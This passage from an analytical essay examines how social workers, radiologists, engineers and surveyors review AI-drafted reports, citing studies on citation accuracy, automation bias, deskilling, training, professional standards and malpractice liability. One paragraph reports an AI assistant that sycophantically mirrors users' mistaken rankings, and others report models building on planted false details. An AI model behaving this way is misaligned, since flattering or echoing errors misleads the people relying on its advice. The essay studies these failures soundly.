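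The social worker's memory is a poor substitute for the audio. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments for court?* (2026) points out that she may have trouble recognising the AI's version of a meeting when she gives evidence months later, especially if she did not review it nearer the time. If she first checks the note after the audio has gone, she can do little more than check that it is coherent. This risk is plausible, but neither JUSTICE nor the Transparency Project gives a figure for how often social workers review notes late or not at all.

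Councils have serious privacy reasons for deleting recordings. A recording of a home visit may include a child's voice, a neighbour's name, a medical history and an allegation of abuse, much of which the social worker would never put in a note. A leaked recording therefore does more harm than a leaked short summary. Parents may also speak less freely if they know the council will keep their words for years. UK data protection law requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. Storing recordings also costs money.

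Those rules do not impose a 30-day limit, though. How long an organisation may keep a recording depends on why it needs it, and resolving a foreseeable court dispute is a legitimate reason. Deleting a recording can also harm the parent whose privacy the deletion is meant to protect. Lefley notes that the police and the Crown Prosecution Service stress the importance of keeping the original audio when they use AI transcription in criminal cases.

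JUSTICE has not proposed a fixed period for keeping recordings in family cases. It wants judges, social workers, families and regulators to work out the standard together. One option would be to keep the audio under restricted access whenever a case might go to court, and delete it when proceedings end. For other cases, the social worker could check the note against the recording before the software deletes it.

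### Links from each sentence to its source

Some drafting software attaches a link to each sentence, so that the reviewer can click on "missed three of her eight contact sessions" and see the contact log. Developers commonly produce these links in one of two ways. In one, the software first finds relevant passages and numbers them, and the language model puts a passage number after each sentence it writes. In the other, the model writes the text first, and a second program looks for the passage that best matches each sentence.

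Neither method guarantees that the passage supports the sentence. In the first, the model generates the passage number just as it generates words. Software can easily confirm that passage 14 exists, but confirming that it supports the claim is harder. In the second, the program may match by similarity, and "the father denied hitting the child" is very similar to "the father admitted hitting the child". A link can also lead to a passage that supports only half the sentence, or to one about a different sibling. If it leads to an AI transcript, the sentence may match words that nobody said, and the reviewer cannot check them against the audio if it no longer exists.

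Citation accuracy has been poor when measured, at least for general-purpose chatbots. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had seven models answer medical questions and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

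In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested professional legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools gave a false answer, or cited a source that did not support the answer, 17% to 33% of the time.

Both studies used models that are now old, and the software had to search the web or a large legal database. Linking to passages in a single case file should be easier. An organisation can measure how often its own software's links fail by checking a random sample. The rule of three applies here too. If none of 100 sampled links fails, as many as 3% of all links could still be bad, or four or five in an assessment with 150 statements.

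Even imperfect links save a lot of time. The social worker in the earlier invented example needed two minutes to trace each of 150 statements to the file. If links cut that to 20 seconds, tracing takes 50 minutes instead of 300. A full check, including four hours to read the file for omissions, then takes six hours instead of just over ten, and the draft saves her four hours compared with writing the assessment by hand.

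But links don't shorten the four hours of reading. If she skips that reading and only follows the links, she can compare every sentence with its source in two hours. She would see that three sessions "did not take place" but miss the health visitor's note about the closed centre.

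## Training reviewers and keeping their skill

A social worker who reads the whole file still has to recognise that the health visitor's note about the closed centre matters. She needs to know her subject well enough to see that a cancelled visit is no evidence against the mother. She also needs to know how the drafting system fails. For example, it may report a session that "did not take place" as one the mother missed. Finally, she needs to be able to check text against evidence by splitting a sentence into separate claims, finding the passage behind each one, and then searching the source material for anything the draft leaves out.

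People often have only some of the skills that review requires. A radiologist with thirty years' experience may know nothing about language models, and the software trainer who could explain their weaknesses can't read an X-ray. A careful proofreader could confirm every quotation in a parenting assessment without noticing that the conclusion is unfair.

Reviewers may not anticipate some AI failures unless they are told about them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a test by Omar and colleagues, who gave six language models 300 invented patient cases, each with one false detail such as a made-up laboratory value. On average, 66% of the outputs built on the false detail as if it were true. Prompts designed to prevent this reduced the figure to 44%. A radiologist who doesn't know about this weakness may take a draft's agreement with a surprising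 entry in the referral note as confirmation, instead of checking the entry.

### Doctors who had taken a course in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

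Doctors offered sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered the partly faulty advice. They put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14 and 18 percentage points respectively. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the doctors with faulty advice put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the bad advice.

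The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or more. The trial does show that 20 hours of training is not enough to protect doctors from bad advice.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same gap. In this trial, also from Pakistan, 58 trained doctors took part to the end. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. The paper concludes that doctors critically need AI education, but both groups had the training, so the trial measured only the effect of access. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they seem to have disregarded some good advice.

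*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared students who had received a lesson on AI with students who had not. Those who had the lesson were about 16 percentage points less likely to accept a suggested prompt during a science task. They also judged more accurately whether the AI's answers were correct, especially when the prompt was precise. This is encouraging, but judging one answer is far easier than reviewing a surveyor's forty-page draft.

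Evidence from people at work is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* surveyed nurses at a Romanian hospital. Those with training in AI governance followed the correct procedure more often, but the link weakened once the researchers adjusted for the nurses' legal literacy. That adjustment could hide a real benefit, since the training was presumably meant to improve legal literacy. The survey also can't show whether the training or the correct practice came first.

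Using the software also may not teach a doctor where it fails. The experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* suggest that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The researchers did not tell the physicians whether anyone had validated the AI, and suspect they assumed it made no errors.

A timely warning may add to the benefit of training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating for each case, which averaged assessments from three language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. But the rating is effectively a second opinion from other software, so the result doesn't show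 that the doctors became better at checking.

### Expertise and the model's confidence

Courses about AI don't teach reviewers most of what they need to know about their own subject. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results.

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study of subject expertise by Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital, published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases, first alone and then with one of two language models, which suggested a diagnosis and gave a rationale. GPT-5, given clinical details and a radiologist's written description of the images, was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o, given the clinical details and the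 images, was right in 27%.

Readers handled the suggestions better when the model was more confident (odds ratio 3.82) and when they had more expertise (odds ratio 2.06). The model's confidence made less difference to experts. If confident suggestions are more often correct, a reader who accepts everything will also do well on them, so the effect of confidence may not reflect good judgement.

A good rationale helped readers accept correct suggestions, but it also multiplied their odds of accepting an incorrect one by 1.71. Greater expertise multiplied those odds by 0.54. For a reader with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion, a better rationale would raise that chance to about 63%, and greater expertise would lower it to about 35%. In one case, the model named the wrong tumour for a mass in a 50-year-old woman's chest wall and gave a persuasive explanation, and four of five readers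 accepted the diagnosis.

Song and colleagues add that expertise can "anchor" the exchange with the model. They seem to mean that an expert's description keeps the model's reasoning tied to the image, which is different from the anchoring bias discussed earlier. AuntMinnie credits the descriptions with raising the model's accuracy from 27% to 76%. But the two setups also used different models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the descriptions.

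An expert can also mislead the model. If her description of the image contains a mistake, the model may reason from it and give an answer that seems to confirm it. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) observed something similar in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, in which 60 people ranked items for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The assistant tended to mirror their mistaken rankings. Training in how to write prompts reduced the mirroring, but errors still carried over into the AI's advice.

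### Finding fewer polyps without AI

Even an expert may lose skill if software does part of her work every day. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). From then on, the doctors worked with or without the software depending on the date. In the three months before its introduction, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

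The fall may not be due to lost skill. The centres performed more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, up from 795) because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and older patients have more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that inspection time could have affected detection significantly. If the busier doctors hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

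During the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, also lower than the 28.4% before its introduction. If AI usually helps, something else may have reduced detection in both groups. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that some trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them have already become worse at detecting adenomas without it. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any decline in detection may have mainly involved less dangerous growths. In a later reply to critics, published alongside the letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), Budzyń and colleagues call their own work hypothesis-generating.

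A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was withdrawn. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The confidence interval allows for a fall to about 23% afterwards, so the trial does not quite rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial would also have missed a decline in finding smaller polyps.

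Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. But this explanation fits poorly with *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a single centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors there kept using AI with some patients, and their detection rate without it did not decline. However, they could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which would have masked a loss. On balance, the Polish result is a reason to monitor unaided performance, but only weak evidence that experienced doctors lose skill within three months.

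### From polyps to reports

Searching a chest X-ray for a nodule is fairly similar to searching the bowel for a polyp, so a radiologist who relies on drafts might lose some of the same skill. Writing a parenting assessment is much less similar, because the social worker has to select what matters in a file, weigh conflicting accounts and explain her conclusion. No laboratory test can confirm that she did it well. Polyp software also leaves the doctor to steer the camera and examine every spot it marks, while drafting software writes the text and often chooses the facts. The social worker could therefore lose more skill than an endoscopist, and her council would find the loss harder to detect.

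A reviewer also normally has the draft in front of her, whereas the Polish doctors' results come from days when the AI was off. Becoming slower at writing reports might not matter if she stayed good at finding errors. It seems possible that she would stay good at finding false statements, but this is less likely for omissions. She can find those only by deciding for herself what the report should contain, which she practises by writing reports.

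Van de Sande and colleagues argue that people who rely on a dependable tool often shift their attention to other parts of the job. A radiologist who no longer dictates normal reports, for example, might spend longer on difficult ones. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmless as long as the institution preserves the skills people need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

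### Juniors who no longer write the first draft

A trainee may never acquire the skill. Trainee radiologists have traditionally learned by writing reports and seeing what the consultant corrects. If software writes the first draft, the department has less need for a trainee to write one, and she may spend much of her training approving the software's text. Yet when she becomes a consultant, the department will need her to catch the software's mistakes.

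Experiments on learning give this worry some support. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews a trial in which 69 novice programmers aged 10 to 17 practised over ten sessions. Those with an AI assistant did far better during practice, but scored 61.3% on a test without it, compared with 62.9% for the others. The review also covers an experiment by Franco and colleagues with 572 university students learning Esperanto. Access to ChatGPT made no difference to their exam results, and students who had it attempted fewer practice questions. AI did not clearly harm learning in either experiment, but the programmers' better work during practice did not lead to better test scores.

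Something similar happened to the seven inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial. They found polyps in 31.9% of colonoscopies before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Almost all of the apparent lasting gain disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy. Three of the doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest gain. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, they report better results in later colonoscopies among trainees who had learned with AI, but their retrospective study covers only six endoscopists.

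AI drafts could also be used for teaching. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes proposals by Pesapane and colleagues for radiologists to record their own impression before seeing the AI's, and for teachers to use the disagreements. A trainee would write and save her own report before opening the draft. She would then list every difference and go back to the image to settle each one, and a consultant would decide those she couldn't. She would practise radiology, learn where the software fails, and get used to checking text against evidence.

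Suppose that 100 X-rays each contain one important finding. The trainee misses 20 of them and the AI misses 10. If their misses are independent, the comparison reveals 18 findings that only the trainee missed and 8 that only the AI missed, but not the 2 that both missed. In practice that last number would probably be higher, because some findings, such as a nodule behind the collarbone, are hard for both to see. Cases with a known outcome, such as a cancer that a later scan confirmed, would reveal some of these shared misses. The exercise also takes longer than writing a report without AI, so a department that bought the software to save time has to set aside time for it.

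### What training requirements contain

The EU AI Act's duty to support staff's AI literacy does not specify training hours, a syllabus or a test. Professional guidance is more specific. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, proposes that sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, receive training before they use an AI tool and stay competent to work without it. When software measures a structure, the sonographer should check that it has marked the right landmarks and that the value is physiologically plausible, and measure again by hand if in doubt. Departments should repeat their own checks when the software version changes. A new version also matters for training, because what reviewers know about the old version's mistakes may be out of date.

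*Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* recommends teaching radiology trainees to recognise invented findings, verify output systematically, and understand that a confident answer may rest on a misread feature of the image. It also suggests that trainees may need more teaching in the basic skill of relating images to symptoms. According to Pedersen and colleagues, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's AI curriculum also addresses "algorithm aversion", the reluctance to use software that could help. A reviewer who trusts a good draft too little can make it worse, so a course that teaches only suspicion could raise the false overturn rate.

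Some courses add practice to the lectures. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits and then used an AI chatbot in a purpose-built web application. But *Implementation of AI in oncology*, a systematic review, found that most projects gave users little or no formal training. In one project, surgeons in training watched a one-minute video before they started.

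## Overturning a draft: authority, deterrents and results

A well-trained reviewer can recognise that a draft is wrong and still sign it. She has formal authority to reject the draft if the rules and the software let her change it or throw it out, but she has practical freedom only if she can do so without serious consequences for herself. A radiologist with an edit button has the authority but little freedom if every substantial edit puts her further behind her colleagues, or if a patient's lawyer could later use the edit against her.

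### Responsible charge in engineering

Professional rules deal mainly with authority, and those for engineers are particularly demanding. Licensed engineers in the United States certify plans and reports with a signature and seal. In North Carolina, an engineer may do this only if she was in "responsible charge" of the work. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors applies this rule to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). The engineer must be able to change or reject the work both while it is in progress and at the end. She must also verify the data she gives the AI, be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, and be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

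The last requirement helps make her authority real, because an engineer who can do the work herself has an alternative to accepting a bad draft. A junior who had only ever approved drafts would probably not meet the requirement.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics opinion from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), shows how responsible charge applies to two AI drafts. In its invented case, Engineer A uses AI to draft both a report on a groundwater contaminant and a set of plans for changing the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The engineer checks the report's key facts against journal articles, but gives the plans only a cursory review and makes some adjustments for local conditions. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and omit safety features required by local regulations.

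NSPE's ethics board concluded that the report was under the engineer's direction and control, but criticised the engineer for uploading the client's confidential information and leaving out citations. It found that the engineer had not been in responsible charge of the plans and that sealing them was unethical.

The opinion also quotes NSPE's definition of responsible charge, which requires an engineer to be involved in developing a document, not just to review it afterwards. Read literally, this would stop a professional from signing any AI draft that she first sees when it is finished. Yet the board accepted the report largely because it was thoroughly checked after the software wrote it. Engineer A had also observed the site for over a year, gathered the material and refined the prompts, and perhaps this counted as involvement. The board compares AI to an engineering intern and says the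 engineer should set guidelines and constraints in advance and challenge its recommendations. It is less clear how much of this an engineer must do when the software finishes a draft in seconds.

A rule of this kind can also help an engineer resist pressure from her manager. He may answer her doubts about a draft by saying that the deadline is tomorrow, but he has much less room to argue if she tells him that the licensing rules forbid her to seal it. Under the North Carolina guidelines, however, she is also fully responsible for the work no matter how much the AI contributed, and she is expected to keep records showing that she was in charge. These duties apply to her and not to the manager, even if he allows her only one afternoon for the check.

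### The surveyors' written decision

The surveyors' body RICS has had a mandatory AI standard in force since 9 March 2026. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out its requirements. The standard covers any AI output that materially affects a surveying service, such as text that forms a significant part of an opinion.

The surveyor must decide whether the output is reliable and put the decision in writing. She must include her assumptions, her main concerns and the reasons for them, whether anything could reduce those concerns, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. A named and suitably qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise this document and accept responsibility for using the output.

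The standard focuses mainly on the surveyor's decision about the output, whereas responsible charge also requires control over how the work was done. RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* is closer to the engineers' view, arguing that a surveyor's judgement should also frame the work at the input stage.

A firm that uses AI to produce a high volume of outputs does not generally need written decisions, but must instead check random samples at regular intervals. This is a sensible way to monitor thousands of routine outputs, but most of them are not judged individually by a surveyor, even though the firm remains accountable for each one.

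### Targets, explanations and clients

Reviewers often have enough time only if they accept the draft. The invented social worker in an earlier section needed about six hours to trace and correct an AI-drafted assessment, and ten to write one herself. If her council schedules six hours and she decides that the draft is too flawed to correct, she has to find at least another four. Cigna's doctors may have had full authority to refuse any denial, but they could hardly have used it often when they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each one.

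A reviewer may also have to give a reason only when she disagrees with the draft. Suppose drafting software lets a radiologist accept a report with one click but asks for a written reason whenever she deletes a finding. The reason is useful to anyone who later audits the deletion, but at the end of a shift she may well leave a doubtful finding in to save a minute.

The RICS standard mostly avoids this problem, because a surveyor must give written reasons whether or not she accepts the output. But if she decides the output is unusable, she must also send the client that conclusion and her reasons, whereas the client sees a favourable decision only on request. Clients ought to know when a firm's software has failed, but the rule means that a surveyor who rejects a draft must write an awkward letter she could have avoided by accepting it. A firm could remove this deterrent by sending clients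 both kinds of decision.

Employers and clients may also have a stake in the draft. A hospital that bought software to save time may see frequent rewriting as a poor return on its money. An expert witness who receives a draft from a solicitor knows that its conclusion suits the side paying her. Colleagues can make such pressure easier to resist, but the mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had just retired.

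### A missed brain bleed before mock jurors

In March 2026, Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature Health* that more directly studied the legal risk of disagreeing with AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, in which 282 adults judged an invented malpractice case. A 50-year-old patient arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke and had a CT scan to rule out a brain bleed before receiving a drug that can make bleeding worse. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The doctors gave the drug, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

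AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when they read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. Among participants who read that the radiologist had looked once without the AI and again with its result, 74 of 140 (53%) sided with the patient.

The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions and the patient suffered the same harm, so participants were responding to how the radiologist had worked. With groups of this size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percentage points. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the order of the readings from the effect of their number, because the radiologist who looked before seeing the AI's result also looked twice. A third version, with two readings after the AI's flag, would have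 helped to separate these effects.

The team had used the same brain bleed in a larger experiment with more than 1,300 participants, covered in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The radiologist missed the bleed in every version.

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| **2025 experiment** | |
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
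| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |
| **2026 experiment** | |
| The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan once, afterwards | 75% |
| The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan before and after | 53% |

A radiologist who believes these figures has a reason to leave the AI's findings in her reports. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, says in Penn State's account, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird adds that the radiologist's caution then exposes patients to unnecessary tests and anxiety.

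Fear of being sued is more likely to stop a radiologist from deleting a false finding than from adding one the AI missed. Deleting a finding that later proves real can lead to a lawsuit like the invented one. Adding a finding carries much less legal risk, since a false alarm usually leads to a further scan. The fear also comes from a skewed sample of cases, because if nine of a radiologist's ten deletions are right, only the tenth is likely to reach a lawyer.

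The verdicts of mock jurors who read a short case online are only a rough guide to how a trial would end, because real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also settle out of court. But a radiologist's behaviour depends on the risk she thinks she runs, which may be quite different from the actual risk.

A hospital could reduce its radiologists' legal risk by having them read each scan twice. Bernstein, interviewed in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), says each practice has to decide for itself how to balance that risk against the extra reading time. Telling jurors the AI's error rates might also help, and it adds no reading time.

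### Blame without much control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can take the blame for a system she barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

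Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but they were working with misleading information in a control room that other people had designed. Plant managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

A social worker can end up in a similar position if software shows her only 400 of a council's 3,000 documents. Every sentence in the draft matches the documents she can see, so she signs. If an inquiry later finds a letter among the other 2,600 that contradicts the assessment, the report will carry her name but not that of the person who configured the filter.

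The idea does not excuse every reviewer who signs a wrong report. A radiologist who signed without looking, even though she had the image on her screen, enough time and no pressure to hurry, had plenty of control. To judge how much of the blame she deserves, an inquiry would have to ask whether she could have caught the error with the time, source material, training and authority she had.

Bernstein's experiments do not show how people divide blame in such cases. In most versions where the AI appeared, it was right and the radiologist was wrong, so there was no software error for which she could be blamed. When both missed the bleed, half the participants sided with the patient, but they judged only the radiologist's liability, not the hospital's or the software developer's.

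### How AI drafts compare with professionals' reports

A reviewer who is free to reject a draft may still replace it with something worse. The risk depends partly on how good the drafts are, and most of the comparisons concern chest X-rays. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, November 2025) tested MAIRA-X, a drafting model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Nine radiologists assessed its reports and the original radiologists' reports on the same images without knowing which were which. The analysis covered 561 cases, each assessed by three of the nine.

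Hong and colleagues made the largest comparison by number of ratings, which appears in the review by Huang and colleagues. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI models with radiologists on 478 emergency patients. *CXR-LLaVA* (January 2025) tested a single model on 150 reports.

| Comparison | Measure | Radiologists' reports | AI reports |
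|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Free of critical errors | 97.0% | 95.4% |
| Hong and colleagues, 8,580 ratings of each kind of report | Acceptable | 73.3% | 70.5% |
| Lim and colleagues, best model | Acceptable as written or with minor changes | 74.3% | 84.5% |
| Lim and colleagues, other four models | The same | 74.3% | 41.1–71.4% |
| *CXR-LLaVA* | The same | 84.0% | 72.7% |

In the MAIRA-X study, the three most senior radiologists re-examined every case in which a reviewer had reported a critical error, and decided by majority. The share of reports free of critical errors then rose to 98.8% for the radiologists' reports and 96.9% for the AI's, but the relative gap between them widened. The AI's reports had critical errors about one and a half times as often as the radiologists' on the first count, and about two and a half times as often after the senior radiologists' review.

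Reviewers found at least one omission in 12.7% of AI reports and 8.0% of the originals, a wider gap than for wrong sentences, which appeared in 12.3% and 11.0%. The AI was weak at detecting misplaced tubes and catheters, which often need urgent attention.

The 8,580 ratings in the Hong study are repeated ratings of the same cases, so they provide less evidence than ratings of 8,580 separate patients would. Raters marked both false negatives (18.5% against 17.8%) and false positives (11.3% against 9.7%) slightly more often for the AI. Huang and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on all these outcomes as very low and judged none of their 101 studies to be at low risk of bias.

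Raters in the Lim study found unacceptable, clinically significant misses in 5.3% of the reports by AIRead, the best model, and 13.9% of the radiologists' reports. One of the study's authors works for Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead. The radiologists' reports had a median length of only five words, and for much of the period trainees wrote most of them. The researchers left out the few reports that compared the image with an earlier one or relied heavily on clinical information, and the raters judged the rest against the image, so a radiologist who knew something useful about the patient from elsewhere could get little credit for it.

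Drafts are weaker in some other kinds of imaging. In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, from February 2026, a specialist compared reports on scans of the lower spine without knowing who had written them. The specialist gave the conclusions in the AI's reports a median score of 2 and those in the radiologists' reports a median of 4.

Critical errors are rare enough in MAIRA-X drafts that even a few careless changes can cancel the benefit of review. If 3.1% of drafts contain a critical error and the radiologist corrects 60% of those, the formula for errors after review shows that she makes the reports worse overall if she introduces a critical error into more than about 1.9% of the sound drafts. Sharma and colleagues did not test radiologists' review of the drafts, and they warn that a radiologist might approve a draft without noticing what it omits.

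The reviewers also seldom agreed on what to change. More than 80% of the errors were each marked by only one of the three reviewers, although they were told to ignore style. When a radiologist corrects a sentence in a draft at work, two of her colleagues might well have left it alone.

### The draft alone and the draft after review

The most direct test compares unreviewed AI output with the same output after a professional has worked on it. Some of the clearest results are now dated, because they predate 2025 and used older models or no real model.

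In the 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, so somebody who accepted them all would have been right 70% of the time. Based on the accuracy rates given earlier, inexperienced radiologists would have been right roughly 62% of the time, moderately experienced ones 64%, and very experienced ones 71%. The two less experienced groups did worse than the suggestions they were judging, and the very experienced group did only slightly better.

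If only one suggestion in ten had been wrong and the experts had behaved the same way, they would have been right about 78% of the time, compared with 90% for accepting every suggestion. But they would probably have behaved differently with better suggestions.

The trial in which GPT-4 alone far outscored the doctors using it on difficult diagnostic cases dates from about the same time. In a later trial, the model alone again did better than the doctors with access to it, even though those doctors had trained in using language models.

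In both trials, the doctor and the model worked from the same written case. The doctor could not examine the patient, telephone the ward or recall an earlier visit. Such trials are a good test of whether doctors or models reason better from the same text, but they exclude one of the main reasons for having a professional review the draft, which is that the professional may have information the model lacks.

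Some newer results are more favourable to combining radiologists and AI. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, from September 2026, radiologists and AI examined 3,902 scans for brain bleeds, and reviewers confirmed 176 bleeds. The AI tools flagged 24 that the first radiologist had missed, including eight that a second radiologist had also missed. The tools also raised false alarms, which a human reader could often dismiss easily. People and software made different mistakes, so each could in principle correct the other. The study does not show how often a radiologist at work would have accepted the right flags and dismissed the wrong ones.

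In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, from August 2026, an AI and a human each read photographs of the back of the eye, and a further step settled their disagreements. In selected settings, this worked about as well as two human readers. According to the study, though, an AI's accuracy on its own does not show how well it works as part of a team. In the AJMC interview, Bernstein says that radiologists seem to be more accurate overall with AI, but that the AI's mistakes can lead them into errors they would not have made alone.

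### When an overturn improves the report

These results support two views of what reviewers do to a good draft. The first is that a reviewer who is less accurate than the software will mostly add errors, because the software is more often right when they disagree. The second is that a reviewer can remove errors the software can't detect, because she has information that it doesn't. A radiologist may know that the patient had an operation last week, and a surveyor has smelled the damp in the room. More accurate software still lacks this information unless somebody supplies it.

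Engineer A knew the site well enough to adjust the AI's plans to local conditions, but still did not notice that safety features were missing.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the software can still improve its drafts if she chooses well when to overturn them. As an invented example, suppose the software gets 50 of 1,000 reports wrong and a radiologist working alone would get 80 wrong. If she overturns a draft only when she can point to evidence the software did not have, she might correct 25 wrong drafts and spoil 5 correct ones. That would leave 30 reports wrong, fewer than either would get wrong alone.

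To find out which view is right in a particular field, researchers would need cases where a reliable answer is available from outside the review. Lim and colleagues used same-day CT scans to check individual findings. For a surveyor's report on damp, the answer might come from what builders found when they opened the wall. The researchers would save each draft before review, then compare the errors in the original drafts, the reviewed drafts and reports that professionals wrote on the same cases without AI. Bernstein describes similar studies, in which radiologists read the same cases under different arrangements, as slow and expensive but the best way to compare those arrangements.

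The reasons for overturning drafts matter as much as the number overturned. Reviewers overturn some drafts because they have evidence the software never received, and others because they read the same evidence differently. If reviewers judge evidence less well than the software, their different readings should spoil more reports than they fix. If reviewers help because they have extra information, overturns that rely on it should mostly be right, and the benefit should shrink when researchers withhold that information from reviewers or also give it to the software.

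In regulatory writing, the software can often have every document the reviewer has, so her advantage has to come from better judgement about what matters. A social worker who has visited the family has information that no file contains, so I expect her decisions to overturn a draft to be worth more. This would be hard to prove, because no later scan can show whether a parenting assessment was right. A panel of experienced social workers could judge the disputed assessments, but radiologists disagreed about most of the errors in chest X-ray reports, and social workers would probably find it even harder to agree about a family.

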